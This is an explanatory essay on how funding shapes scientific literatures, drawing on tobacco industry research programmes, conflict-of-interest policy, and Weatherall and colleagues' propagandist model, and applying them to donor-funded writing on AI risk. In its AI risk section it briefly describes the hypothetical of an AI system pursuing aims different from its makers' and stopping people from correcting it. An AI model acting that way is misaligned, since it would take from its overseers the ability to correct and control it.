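# Funded doubt and funded advocacy: tobacco, climate, nutrition, drug policy and the literature on AI risk

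## What funded doubt and funded advocacy are

People who cannot judge a scientific dispute for themselves often go by how many articles or experts are on each side. But research and writing cost money, so the number of articles on each side depends partly on what funders choose to pay for. Historians and health researchers have traced this problem in disputes over smoking, climate change, nutrition and drug policy. It now arises over artificial intelligence (AI) as well, because philanthropic donors have paid for a large part of the writing that warns of an AI catastrophe.

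A count of papers can mislead, as the early literature on 5G mobile networks shows. *The population health effects from 5G* (De Vocht and Albers, 2022) collected the first fifteen reviews, commentaries and opinion articles on 5G and health, which appeared between 2018 and 2021. By its coding, nine reported harm for every effect they covered, four reported no harm and two were mixed. Eight of the nine had authors with links to groups that campaign on mobile phone radiation, and one researcher led three of them and co-wrote a fourth. None of the nine assessed the quality of the studies it relied on, while five of the other six did, though two of those five had ties to industry. Most of the campaign links were memberships and advisory posts, not payments, so conviction may have contributed more to this count than money did.

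The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues in *Experts* (2001) that agreement from additional experts is further evidence for a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. The likelihood ratio of an expert's endorsement is how many times more probable the endorsement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one expert would endorse a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, a ratio of 2. If a second expert repeats the first one's opinion nine times in ten, whatever the truth, the probability that both endorse the claim is 0.72 if it is true and 0.36 if it is false. The ratio is still 2, so the second opinion adds no evidence, and neither would a hundredth of the same kind.

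A sponsor can have this effect without any expert copying another. If a tenth article would have appeared with the same conclusion whether or not the claim was true, it gives a reader no evidence beyond the first nine. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle. He argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, though he agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea.

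### Doubt, advocacy and conflict of interest

Funded doubt is research and publicity paid for by someone who gains if people think a finding of harm is unsettled. The best-known statement of this aim, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 document by the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*. Its author thought doubt was the best way to compete with the facts the public already knew about smoking and disease, and proposed putting defensive text into cigarette advertisements. By then the industry had been practicing this for fifteen years, since setting up its Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954.

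Funded advocacy is research and publicity paid for by someone who wants a cause or policy to succeed, whether or not they profit from it. Coefficient Giving (2025), a philanthropic organisation, describes itself as the first major funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more housebuilding. It credits its grantees with leading the way to new housing measures in New York and California.

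A funder of doubt can succeed by keeping a question unresolved. A funder of advocacy normally has to get a claim accepted and acted on, which is harder. Uncertainty can help advocates too, though. Some of the 5G articles invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious possible harm justifies action before the harm is proven. The categories also overlap. Food companies that pay for research on single nutrients and use it to present their products as good for public health are advocates who profit. Knowing whether work was funded as doubt or as advocacy doesn't establish whether it is true.

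Much of the medical literature takes its definition of a conflict of interest from *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter in a 2009 report by the Institute of Medicine. It defines a conflict as a situation in which a secondary interest, such as income, might unduly sway a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as the integrity of research. The conflict is the risk of undue influence, so it exists whether or not anyone is swayed, and pointing it out doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. The definition rests on circumstances because outsiders can seldom establish a motive, and trying to would be slow and intrusive. Most readers also can't judge the work on its merits, which is why they needed an expert. Career advancement, recognition and favours to friends are secondary interests too, but policies concentrate on money because it is easier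 to measure, not because it necessarily corrupts more. Many policies don't define the term. Of 54 manuals for writing clinical guidelines that dealt with disclosure, only 19 did so, according to *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding*.

Whether a strong belief counts as a conflict of interest is disputed, and the question matters a good deal for funded advocacy. In 2005 a Scottish judge, ruling against a lifelong smoker who had sued Imperial Tobacco, held that the company's paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had spent their careers on the subject. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, think this is backwards. They argue that a conflict of interest is something a person could in theory give up, as one can sell shares but cannot shed one's training. It pushes in a predictable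 direction, and it can reach far beyond the individual because sponsorship works as "a megaphone" for one set of views. They consider beliefs merely interests, which everybody has. They also warn against committees treating beliefs as conflicts, citing an analysis of US Food and Drug Administration advisory panels in which every exclusion for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry.

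De Vocht and Albers disagree with Bero and Grundy and count membership of a campaigning organisation as a non-financial conflict that authors should report. The two positions are closer than they look, because de Vocht and Albers ask only for disclosure, and Bero and Grundy, who object chiefly to excluding people for their beliefs, also want those beliefs disclosed. A researcher who believes in a cause has an interest, but one whose job depends on a donor who shares the belief also has a financial tie. The researcher could give up that tie, and anyone can predict which way it would bias them.

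### Three things money can change

Money can change what researchers find, what they publish, and how much anyone writes.

Funding can change findings through the design of a study. *Industry funding by itself is not a reason for rating down studies* lists some of the methods that favour a sponsor's drug. One is to compare the drug with a placebo when a proven treatment exists. Another is to use a composite outcome, which combines events of unequal importance, so a drop in minor complaints can look like a broader success. Study design can also favour sponsors outside medicine. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 publications on how eight industries influence science. One of its cases is a mining company in Papua New Guinea that underestimated the harm from its mine by failing to measure certain variables.

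Sponsors can also control whether research is published. Legg and colleagues describe gambling companies that required scientists to sign away their right to publish, and drug companies that threatened legal action against researchers with unwelcome results. This selection can make the published research misleading even if every study, published or not, is sound. Within a single paper, a sponsor can have an awkward result played down or left out, which makes the paper itself misleading.

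Volume is the least visible of the three. One trial of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal appeared in six different journals under different authors' names. A reader who counts papers would count that trial six times, however good it was. A funder can get the same result less crudely, with entirely original work. If ten researchers lean towards each side of a question and each writes one article a year, the yearly count is ten against ten. If a funder gives one side enough assistants and free time to write three articles each, the count becomes thirty against ten, though nobody has changed an opinion or bent a result. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) discusses this practice as "industrial selection", in which a company finds scientists whose methods or questions already suit it and pays for more of what they were already doing.

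A study can become biased only by the first two routes, when somebody designs it to favor one side or trims the results before they appear. Volume can make a whole literature lopsided without either. Every article in it may be sound, complete and sincerely argued, so a referee who checks the articles one at a time will find nothing wrong. The literature is lopsided because nobody had the money to write the missing articles.

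It is also the hardest of the three to call a distortion, since nobody has a neutral figure for how many articles a subject deserves. Coefficient Giving argues that markets underpay for some kinds of work, including AI safety, because the rewards for building more capable systems are immediate and go to the companies, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people. If that is right, donors' money may bring a neglected subject nearer to the attention it merits. The argument is reasonable, but the funder of almost any cause can make it. Goldman warns that researchers in a field that competes for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, and that a newcomer has great difficulty detecting this when the whole field does it.

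### AI risk writing and its donors

AI risk writing consists of papers, reports, books and posts arguing that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction or permanent loss of control. These writers argue that companies are building systems that may come to surpass people at most intellectual work, and that nobody yet has a dependable way to make such systems keep to human instructions and values. A system that had different aims from its makers and was more capable than them might pursue those aims and stop people from correcting it. Competition adds to the risk, because a company that slows down to work on safety may lose ground to one that does not. The writers conclude that, unless researchers find reliable methods in time, the technology has what *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) calls "a good chance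 of destroying humanity".

Many of the people who hold this view belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and whose donors have funded much writing on AI risk. Its largest AI funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017).

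### Five questions for comparing cases

Cigarette makers and AI donors differ in so many ways that a general similarity between them proves little. Five questions allow a closer comparison.

1. Who pays? The name on an article may not answer this. Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019), in *Are industry-funded charities promoting “advocacy-led studies” or “evidence-based science”?*, point out that multinational companies often fund charities, which then support research and promote policies that suit the companies. Coca-Cola created a Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness, whose position statements on nutrition did not come out under the company's own name.

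2. What does the payer stand to gain? It may be sales, protection from lawsuits or a change in the law, or only the success of a cause. The size of the stake matters as well as its direction. By the Institute of Medicine's test, which *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* summarises, the likelihood that a conflict does damage depends on the value of the secondary interest, the scope of the relationship with the payer and how much discretion the professional has.

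3. What does the money buy? Studies are only the beginning of the list. Legg and colleagues sorted what industries do into nineteen strategies, among them creating journals, recruiting experts as spokesmen, training journalists, attacking hostile scientists and lobbying for rules of evidence that few studies of harm could meet. They found the tobacco industry using all nineteen and the gambling industry ten. Their review covers companies only, so it leaves open how many of the nineteen a philanthropic donor would use.

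4. Does anyone hide the payment, or hide knowledge that contradicts the funded work? These are separate faults. A company can sponsor research quite openly while it keeps its own damaging results in a drawer. In the 1960s the head of the Lead Industry Association assured a subcommittee on pollution that lead was no hazard to public health in America, after the association had suppressed research that did not support this. Where a payer holds back contrary evidence, honest error no longer explains what the payer says in public. A donor who believes the work and has nothing in the drawer may still be wrong, but is not deceiving anyone.

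5. Does independent evidence exist against which to check the funded work? Absence of a payment is not enough to make evidence independent. In Goldman's sense, the evidence must have had some chance of coming out differently if the claim were false, either because somebody ran a separate experiment or because somebody went through the original reasons critically before agreeing. Smoking left a record in deaths, which researchers with no tie to the industry could count. Human extinction has no such record, so a reader of AI risk writing can check the argument only in parts, for instance by looking at whether existing systems keep to their instructions.

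## What the tobacco industry paid for

Evidence against cigarettes had been building for more than a decade before the tobacco companies organised a joint reply. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking with lung cancer in 1939. In 1950 researchers in America and Britain found that lung cancer patients had smoked more than comparable patients without the disease, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill confirmed the British result with a larger group in 1952. These studies left open the possibility that something else made people both smoke and get cancer. That became harder to argue in 1953, when Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that mice painted with tar from cigarette smoke had grown tumours.

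On 14 December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response to evidence linking smoking to cancer with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. They agreed that no company would try to win customers by hinting that its own brand was safer. *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt, 2007) describes the advice they got from John Hill, who had given up smoking for his health. Hill thought advertising could not restore confidence because people know advertisers are self-interested. He also rejected personal attacks on researchers and blanket assurances of safety. He wanted the industry to take charge of the science, because the public saw scientists as more disinterested than the companies. He had his staff look for scientists who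 already doubted the link, especially any with another explanation for cancer.

### Grants that went around the question

The companies announced their programme on 4 January 1954 in the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers*, a full-page advertisement that ran in 448 newspapers. It said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and no agreement about what caused it. The companies promised to pay for research into every aspect of smoking and health, under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity and national repute".

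They chose Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist with high standing in cancer research. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* points out that his deputy, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor above it in the Empire State Building. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet presenting the views of scientists who doubted the case against smoking. The committee only had to select these views, not pay for them. Weatherall and colleagues later modelled this tactic.

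Most of the grants went to work that could not settle whether smoking caused disease. In 1959 Little listed the committee's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. He did not name smoking, though "environmental factors" may have included it. Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for the industry, observed privately in 1963 that most of the research was too diffuse and basic to test the theory that cigarettes caused disease. Some of the research may have been good, but the companies publicised their total spending, which passed $300 million over about forty years, as a sign of how hard they were looking for an answer. By funding research on other subjects, they could keep reporting that nobody had found proof.

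In March 1964, two months after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer, the committee became the Council for Tobacco Research. Lawyers took over many of its funding decisions from 1966, as Bero describes in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. The council had a board of respected scientists to review applications, but "special projects", which lawyers helped to choose and design, could bypass it. These projects received at least $14.6 million between 1972 and 1991, only about a twentieth of the $300 million. Ernest Pepples, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, explained in 1978 that they helped the industry find scientists and doctors who might testify in lawsuits or before legislators. Law firms also paid for research directly, on subjects such as stress, low-protein diets and the genetics of lung disease. Involving lawyers also meant that the industry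 could use legal privilege to keep awkward results out of court.

When passive smoking became an issue, three tobacco companies set up the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. Outside scientists reviewed one set of its projects, and 70 per cent of those dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives picked another set, which received about a quarter of the money between 1989 and 1993. Almost two-thirds of the executives' projects concerned tobacco smoke, but most projects in the set measured exposure rather than health effects. Such work could support the industry's claim that people breathed in too little smoke to be harmed. Witnesses against smoking restrictions cited one of the center's studies, which had concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean where people smoked moderately. A congressional subcommittee later found that the study's data had been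 altered and fabricated.

Some of the industry's money went to research with no visible connection to smoking. In the 1990s Philip Morris gave $15 million a year for 15 years to a basic biology institute in California, as Science reported in *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist associated with the institute, stressed that the grant came with no strings attached. He may well have been right, since the company could benefit from good science it did not control. Bero reports that in one of its grant programmes, the company considered whether a project would add to its credibility.

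The companies closed the council and the center under the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, which settled claims by 46 states. Philip Morris started a programme with a similar structure two years later, and three of the programme's six scientific advisers had ties to the center.

### A rival for Hirayama's study

In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had up to twice the lung cancer risk of those married to non-smokers, and that the risk rose with the husband's smoking. Regulators cited the study more than almost any other. Hong and Bero's *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* identifies 48 documents in tobacco companies' internal files about a plan to counter Hirayama's findings.

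The plan rested on a legitimate objection. Some women who say they have never smoked do smoke, and smokers tend to marry smokers. Researchers may therefore attribute cancers to a husband's smoke that were caused by his wife's own smoking. Suppose that passive smoking did no harm, that smokers had ten times the normal risk, and that 5 per cent of the supposedly non-smoking wives of smokers secretly smoked, against 2 per cent of the wives of non-smokers. The smokers' wives would then have 1.45 times the normal risk and the non-smokers' wives 1.18 times, a spurious excess of about 23 per cent. For the risk to appear doubled, about 15 per cent of the smokers' wives would have to smoke secretly. A high rate of concealment in Japan would have been a serious problem for Hirayama's findings.

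Researchers can check for this by testing urine for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Industry executives believed that only a study by Japanese investigators in Japan would be credible. In 1991 Robert Pages of Philip Morris described a plan with two Japanese scientists as principal investigators. Chris Proctor, chief scientist of British American Tobacco, would be a "behind-the-scenes" director, and his name should not appear on any publication. Executives discussed paying through the Center for Indoor Air Research as a "cover", but in the end several companies paid directly. Covington & Burling received $30,000 to manage the project, and a consultant, Peter Lee, received $5,000.

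Hong and Bero found seven drafts of the resulting paper. The first named only the Japanese investigators, Eiji Yano and Jun Kagawa, as authors. The second added Lee, and from the third onwards Lee was the sole author, although the original plan had excluded him even as a co-author. The files contain no explanation for the change. The article came out in 1995, after at least one journal had rejected it. It covered 400 married women. According to Hong and Bero, its main finding was that 22 of 106 who said they had never smoked were misclassified. Lee concluded that studies like Hirayama's had "little scientific basis". When he acknowledged money from several tobacco companies, he did not mention that an industry scientist had supervised the research and a law firm had managed it.

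Yano had kept the original data. He learned that Lee had published the study only when he came across Hong and Bero's article. He then reported that Lee had left out results that did not support the misclassification argument, and he found that the conclusion changed when the full data were used.

Lee may have been sincere. In 1991 he called collecting good Japanese data on misclassification "just about the most important thing that needs doing". Hiring him was a small-scale example of industrial selection. A European study published in 1998 later found that non-smokers exposed to tobacco smoke at work had a 17 per cent higher risk of lung cancer. The tendency of smokers to marry smokers is a much less obvious explanation for that result.

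### A review of infant deaths

The industry was involved in the Japanese study from the start, but Philip Morris intervened in a review of sudden infant death syndrome after its author had reached a conclusion the company disliked. Its executives feared that harm to babies would become an emotional argument for smoke-free homes and workplaces, and they looked for consultants who could write about the subject. Lee co-wrote the first industry-funded review, which suggested that other factors might explain the association between parents' smoking and infant deaths. By 2004, the only later article that had cited it was the industry's next review.

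Philip Morris commissioned the second review in 1997 from another consultant, Frank Sullivan, who wrote it with Susan Barlow. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (2005) compares an early draft, a late draft and the published article. In the first draft, Sullivan concluded that smoking during pregnancy and secondhand smoke after birth were both independent risk factors. Company scientists sent comments and met him. In the final version, he emphasised smoking in pregnancy and called the effect of secondhand smoke after birth "less well established". To support this, he added descriptions of Lee's review and a 1999 study that found no effect but had too few cases to detect one reliably. He also added criticism of a National Cancer Institute report that took the opposite view.

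The drafts do not prove that the company's money determined the review's conclusion. Experts often revise reviews after comments, and Sullivan may have found some of these persuasive. But the comments came from only one interested party, and readers did not know about them. The review, published in 2001, disclosed that Philip Morris had funded it but not that the executives had taken part in preparing it. By 2004 at least 19 medical publications had cited it.

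### Controversy in the newspapers

Few people outside medicine read such articles, and the industry also tried to influence press coverage. Kennedy and Bero (1999), in *Print media coverage of research on passive smoking*, examined 180 articles from the five largest American newspapers and 92 from magazines, published between 1981 and 1994. Of these 272 articles, 168 would have left readers thinking that the research was still controversial. The proportion did not fall as the evidence accumulated, even after major official reports in 1986 and 1992.

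The industry influenced coverage more through its spokesmen than through the studies it funded. Only 15 of the 121 studies that the journalists cited came from projects or publications that the industry had sponsored, but 52 per cent of the newspaper articles quoted a spokesman, usually alleging vague faults in other people's methods. Because journalists habitually quoted both sides, a company representative could appear beside a scientist whether or not he had any evidence. Magazines that took tobacco advertising were much more likely than those that did not to present the research as controversial (72 per cent against 31 per cent), but newspapers showed no such pattern. The difference among magazines may be partly due to their subject matter, since a health magazine has other reasons to refuse the advertising and accept the research.

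The finding about controversy is also easy to overstate, because Kennedy and Bero's coders separately judged that 94 per cent of the newspaper articles presented passive smoking as a health hazard. A typical reader therefore learned that other people's smoke was dangerous and that some people disputed the research.

### What the lawsuits brought out

The tobacco companies never meant to publish most of the papers this history relies on. Whistleblowers leaked some of them in the mid-1990s, and researchers published the first analysis in 1995. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* treats that analysis as a turning point in tobacco control. Lawsuits and the 1998 settlement then forced the companies to release millions more pages. Brown & Williamson's 1969 document on doubt was also internal, though some later accounts attribute it to R. J. Reynolds.

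The files contain research as well as strategy. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970. Scientists there found that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette was more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, but the company did not publish the result. In 1986 a lawyer for Brown & Williamson advised that its sister companies abroad should "cease producing information" that could help people suing it.

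Many of the scholars who study these files oppose the industry, and public health bodies have paid for their work. The American Cancer Society, for instance, helped fund Bero's research. The scholars also choose which pages to quote. But the archive is public, so others can check the quotations, and the companies had a chance to answer the evidence in court.

The US government sued the tobacco companies under a racketeering law best known for its use against organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler heard 84 witnesses over nine months and made more than 4,000 findings of fact. She ruled in 2006 that the companies had conspired for over fifty years to deceive the public about smoking, partly by suppressing research and destroying documents. The most useful summary of her findings is *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief by the Department of Justice, which won the case. According to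 the brief, the companies had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke when they published the Frank Statement, in which they said they believed their products were not injurious.

In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Kessler (2006) found that scientists had reached no consensus before the Surgeon General's report of 1964, though the evidence was growing and the companies recognised this internally. Someone outside the industry could therefore have said honestly in 1954 that the question was open, but the companies knew things that made it dishonest for them to say so in the way they did.

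The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that her penalties were light because an earlier appeal ruling had limited what she could order. Philip Morris and its parent said that neither the law nor the evidence supported the verdict. On appeal, however, the companies challenged her reading of the law but none of her findings of fact. In 2009 the appeal judges upheld her ruling that the companies were liable.

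### How much delay?

The court did not have to decide whether the campaign had worked. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit wrote in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009) that fraud law punishes the scheme, "not its success". Many writers nonetheless treat success as established. For example, *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* (Matthes, Fabbri, Dance and colleagues, 2023) says that the industry's disinformation significantly delayed efforts to deal with tobacco's harm.

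The evidence is fairly good for particular regulations. In the early 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency invited comments on a draft report that classed secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer. Of 107 submissions, 69 called its conclusions invalid, and 49 of those came from people with industry ties. They drew heavily on conference papers that had not been peer reviewed, and the industry had sponsored several of the conferences. Bero thinks the volume of comments probably delayed the report, but that some of the criticisms were valid and improved it. The companies then sued, and in 1998 a federal judge threw the assessment out on procedural grounds. Its validity remained in doubt until 2002, more because of the litigation than because of funded research.

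Washington and Maryland, however, restricted smoking in workplaces during the 1990s despite a campaign that used the industry's studies, while a similar federal proposal failed. In the two states, people on both sides relied more on arguments unrelated to science. The strategy may have been losing credibility as early as 1958, when someone at Liggett & Myers, another cigarette maker, wrote that the constant repetition of "not proven" had thoroughly discredited the research committee.

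Other factors also kept people smoking and delayed government action. Nicotine is addictive, and the companies advertised, lobbied and offered voluntary agreements to head off binding rules. Officials and doctors were cautious too. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* records that when health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking, they wanted a solution that would "interfere least with the freedom of industry". The Surgeon General then let the industry's lobbying arm take part in nominating the commission's members. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* also blames government, universities, foundations and health bodies for paying for endless research instead of acting. On that view, the industry succeeded partly by getting its opponents to behave as if more research were the answer.

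The effect of the tobacco companies' research is hard to separate from that of their advertising and lobbying, because there is no comparable period without the research and because the companies used all three together. A funded study could provide a witness, a press release and an argument for a lobbyist. A committee of experts for the World Health Organization concluded in 2000 that the companies had slowed tobacco control around the world, but that the number of resulting deaths might never be known. The research programme very probably contributed to the delay and held up at least one important report, but the evidence does not show that it accounts for the decades that passed before most countries restricted smoking.

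### The industry's science since 2017

Cigarette companies still pay for science, and much of it now concerns products they present as alternatives to cigarettes. The TobaccoTactics page *Influencing Science*, which draws on work by University of Bath researchers critical of the industry, describes how Philip Morris International has funded research through the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World since the foundation's creation in 2017. Some of that research blamed public health groups and the media for the slowing decline in smoking. Many universities and journals refuse to deal with the industry directly, and the Bath researchers think the companies use organizations like the foundation to regain acceptance.

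Companies also fund studies of new products for simpler reasons. They have to show regulators how the products perform, and outsiders may have little reason to pay for the trials. Most of the literature can still end up coming from the sellers. The Bath group's 2022 review of heated tobacco products, which warm tobacco without burning it, covered 40 clinical trials, according to the TobaccoTactics page *Influencing Science Case Studies*. Of these, 29 had ties to the industry, and the reviewers judged that the trials were not enough to tell whether the products benefit public health.

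## How true but selected findings mislead

In 1954, the tobacco companies' research committee sent out a pamphlet of doubts it had collected without needing to invent any. Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model to find out how far such collecting can mislead people who reason correctly from everything they hear. They could simulate the same scientific dispute with and without a propagandist and compare what people ended up believing, which is impossible with the real history of smoking.

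### Two actions and a sceptical public

The scientists in the model choose between two actions, such as an old treatment and a new one. Everyone knows that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, but the scientists know only that its success rate is either a small amount above 0.5 or the same amount below it. If that amount is 0.05, they are trying to work out whether B's rate is 0.55 or 0.45.

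Each scientist starts with a random credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that B is better. In every round, those with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times. The rest use A, which teaches them nothing about B. The scientists share their results either with the whole community or with two neighbours in a ring, then revise their credences by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. With rates of 0.55 and 0.45, each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. Six successes and four failures therefore multiply the odds by 1.22 twice, or by about 1.49 in total.

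A run ends when every scientist has given up on B or has a credence in it above 0.99. Weatherall and colleagues wanted to know what the public believes when scientists reach the right answer, so they excluded the runs in which the scientists agreed on the wrong one. These were never more than a tenth of all runs.

Policy makers do no experiments and hear results directly from only some of the scientists. Their initial credences that B is better are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so they start out doubting it. The propagandist sees every scientist's results, can reach every policy maker, and wants all the policy makers to prefer A.

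### Selective sharing

In selective sharing, the propagandist passes on to the policy makers only those studies from each round in which B succeeded less than half the time. The results are real, and the propagandist has no influence on the scientists. Yet under many settings the scientists became almost certain that B was better, while the policy makers became almost certain that it was worse. Without the propagandist, the policy makers were only slightly behind the scientists.

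Suppose scientists run twenty studies of B with ten trials each, and the true rate is 0.55. By chance, about 26 per cent of such studies, or about five of the twenty, will show fewer than five successes. The propagandist shows a reader five studies with four successes each. A study with four successes and six failures divides the odds by 1.22 twice, which multiplies them by 0.67, so five such studies multiply them by 0.134. A reader who began with a credence of 0.5 and takes the five studies as a fair sample should end with a credence of about 0.12.

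Another reader sees the same five studies but knows that scientists ran twenty and that the propagandist shared every result below half. She can infer that each of the other fifteen had at least five successes. The probability of this for a single study is 0.738 if the true rate is 0.55 and 0.496 if it is 0.45, so each unseen study multiplies the odds that B is better by about 1.49, and all fifteen together multiply them by almost 400. After allowing for the five bad results, she has odds of about 53 to 1, a credence of 0.98. She would have reached much the same figure by seeing all twenty studies with a typical total of 110 successes in 200 trials.

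The difference between 0.12 and 0.98 comes entirely from knowing how many studies exist and how the propagandist chose among them, and a propagandist has no reason to tell her the total. If scientists had run only ten studies, the five she didn't see would almost exactly cancel the five she saw, and she should stay at about 0.5.

Policy makers in the model do better when they consult more scientists directly, but they may have to consult many. When all twenty scientists in the example are testing B, an average study multiplies the odds by 1.22, while an average study with a below-half result divides them by about 1.84. The propagandist has about five of these below-half studies to share each round, so a policy maker would have to hear directly from 16 of the twenty scientists to outweigh them. This calculation counts a bad result twice if both its author and the propagandist report it. Weatherall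 and colleagues do the same in their main simulations, on the grounds that repetition makes evidence more persuasive. They also ran a version without double counting, in which the propagandist was weaker. Without double counting, nine scientists would be enough in the example.

The propagandist has fewer misleading results to choose from when B's advantage is greater or the studies are larger. With ten trials per study, 26 per cent of studies come out below half if B's true rate is 0.55, but only 17 per cent if it is 0.6 and 5 per cent if it is 0.7. At a rate of 0.55, about 13 per cent of studies with 100 trials come out below half, and fewer than one in a thousand of those with 1,000 trials. In the simulations, policy makers found the truth in spite of the propagandist when B's advantage was great enough or the studies were large enough. Medical research gives a propagandist more misleading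 results to choose from, because human bodies vary so much that sound studies often conflict.

If each policy maker listens to a fixed number of scientists, a larger scientific community often leaves policy makers worse informed, because it produces more results that mislead by chance, which the propagandist can share. For the same reason, if a community can run 100 trials each round, having two scientists run 50 each protects the public better than having ten run 10 each.

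Slow agreement among scientists can also be harmful. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found in an earlier version of the model that scientists who communicate less, and so take longer to agree, are less likely to settle early on the wrong theory. But if the propagandist's results outweigh those the policy makers hear directly, every extra round of debate makes the policy makers' beliefs worse. A long debate may also harm the scientists' own beliefs. Michelini, Oso and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Misinterpreted Evidence on Scientific Inquiry*, modelled scientists who sometimes misread their evidence. When the misreading was severe, a longer period of competition between theories made the community more likely to agree on a wrong one.

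### Biased production

In biased production, the propagandist uses a research budget to run trials of B by the same methods as the scientists, but publishes only the studies in which B succeeded less than half the time. Adding scientists always helps policy makers in this case, because they contribute honest results without giving the propagandist any material. A larger budget makes policy makers' beliefs worse, but how the propagandist divides it among studies matters just as much.

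Weatherall and colleagues describe the two extreme ways to divide 1,000 trials into studies. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly favour B and leave the propagandist with nothing to publish. A thousand studies of one trial each would produce about 450 failures, and the propagandist could publish only these to make it look as if B never worked. The table adds two intermediate cases, assuming that B's true success rate is 0.55 and that the reader takes the published studies as a fair sample.

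| How the propagandist divides 1,000 trials | Studies likely to come out below half | Typical effect on the reader's odds that B is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 studies of 1 trial | 450 | divided by about 10^39 |
| 100 studies of 10 trials | 26 | divided by about 8 million |
| 10 studies of 100 trials | 1 or 2 | divided by about 5 |
| 1 study of 1,000 trials | almost always none | no change |

Readers would dismiss 450 one-patient studies, so in practice a propagandist would run the smallest studies that readers still take seriously. Scientists' career incentives make this easier, because universities reward frequent publication and journals prefer positive findings, and both encourage small studies. Weatherall and colleagues propose that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, and that scientists get more credit for strong studies that find no effect.

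They also argue that biased production is often the worse tactic for the propagandist. It costs money, it may not produce the desired results, and readers may dismiss the work once they learn who paid for it. When a field is large and its question is difficult, independent scientists will produce enough misleading results without the propagandist's funding.

Outsiders can seldom prove that a company is publishing selectively. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several important accounts at once. The company had acted during a surge of hate speech around protests in 2020, and hate speech then declined on every platform, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no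 published Facebook research on a measure that failed. They think the company had probably tried other measures. Only Facebook knows how many, and outside readers need that number just as the reader of the five studies did.

They also criticise the statistical standards in research on Facebook's effects. In one study of well-being, researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, accepted benefits at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. A collaboration on the 2020 US election, by contrast, corrected its results for the number of outcomes it had tested. It found a 2.6 per cent reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using Facebook, but the p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after the correction, so it reported no significant effect. The correction is good practice in a study with many outcomes, so the election researchers may well have been right to use it, but the lenient test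 for benefits is harder to defend.

### Journalists who report both sides

People who don't mean to deceive anyone can also distort the evidence. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who was the policy makers' only source of information. In each round, the journalist reported one result that favoured A and one that favoured B. If one side had no new result, the journalist repeated an old one. For comparison, they modelled a journalist who reported two results at random and another who reported everything.

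Balanced reporting never made policy makers' beliefs more accurate than the alternatives did, and often made them much less accurate. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, because the results favouring B were stronger on average, but they moved slowly. With ten trials per study and a true rate of 0.55, a typical balanced pair of results multiplies the odds that B is better by about 1.11, while two random results multiply them by about 1.49. Policy makers would therefore need almost four times as many balanced pairs as random pairs to become equally confident.

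From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to give balanced coverage of controversial subjects. Newspapers followed a similar custom when they quoted tobacco spokesmen beside scientists. The journalist in the model is more careful than many of those reporters were, because he always has a study for each side.

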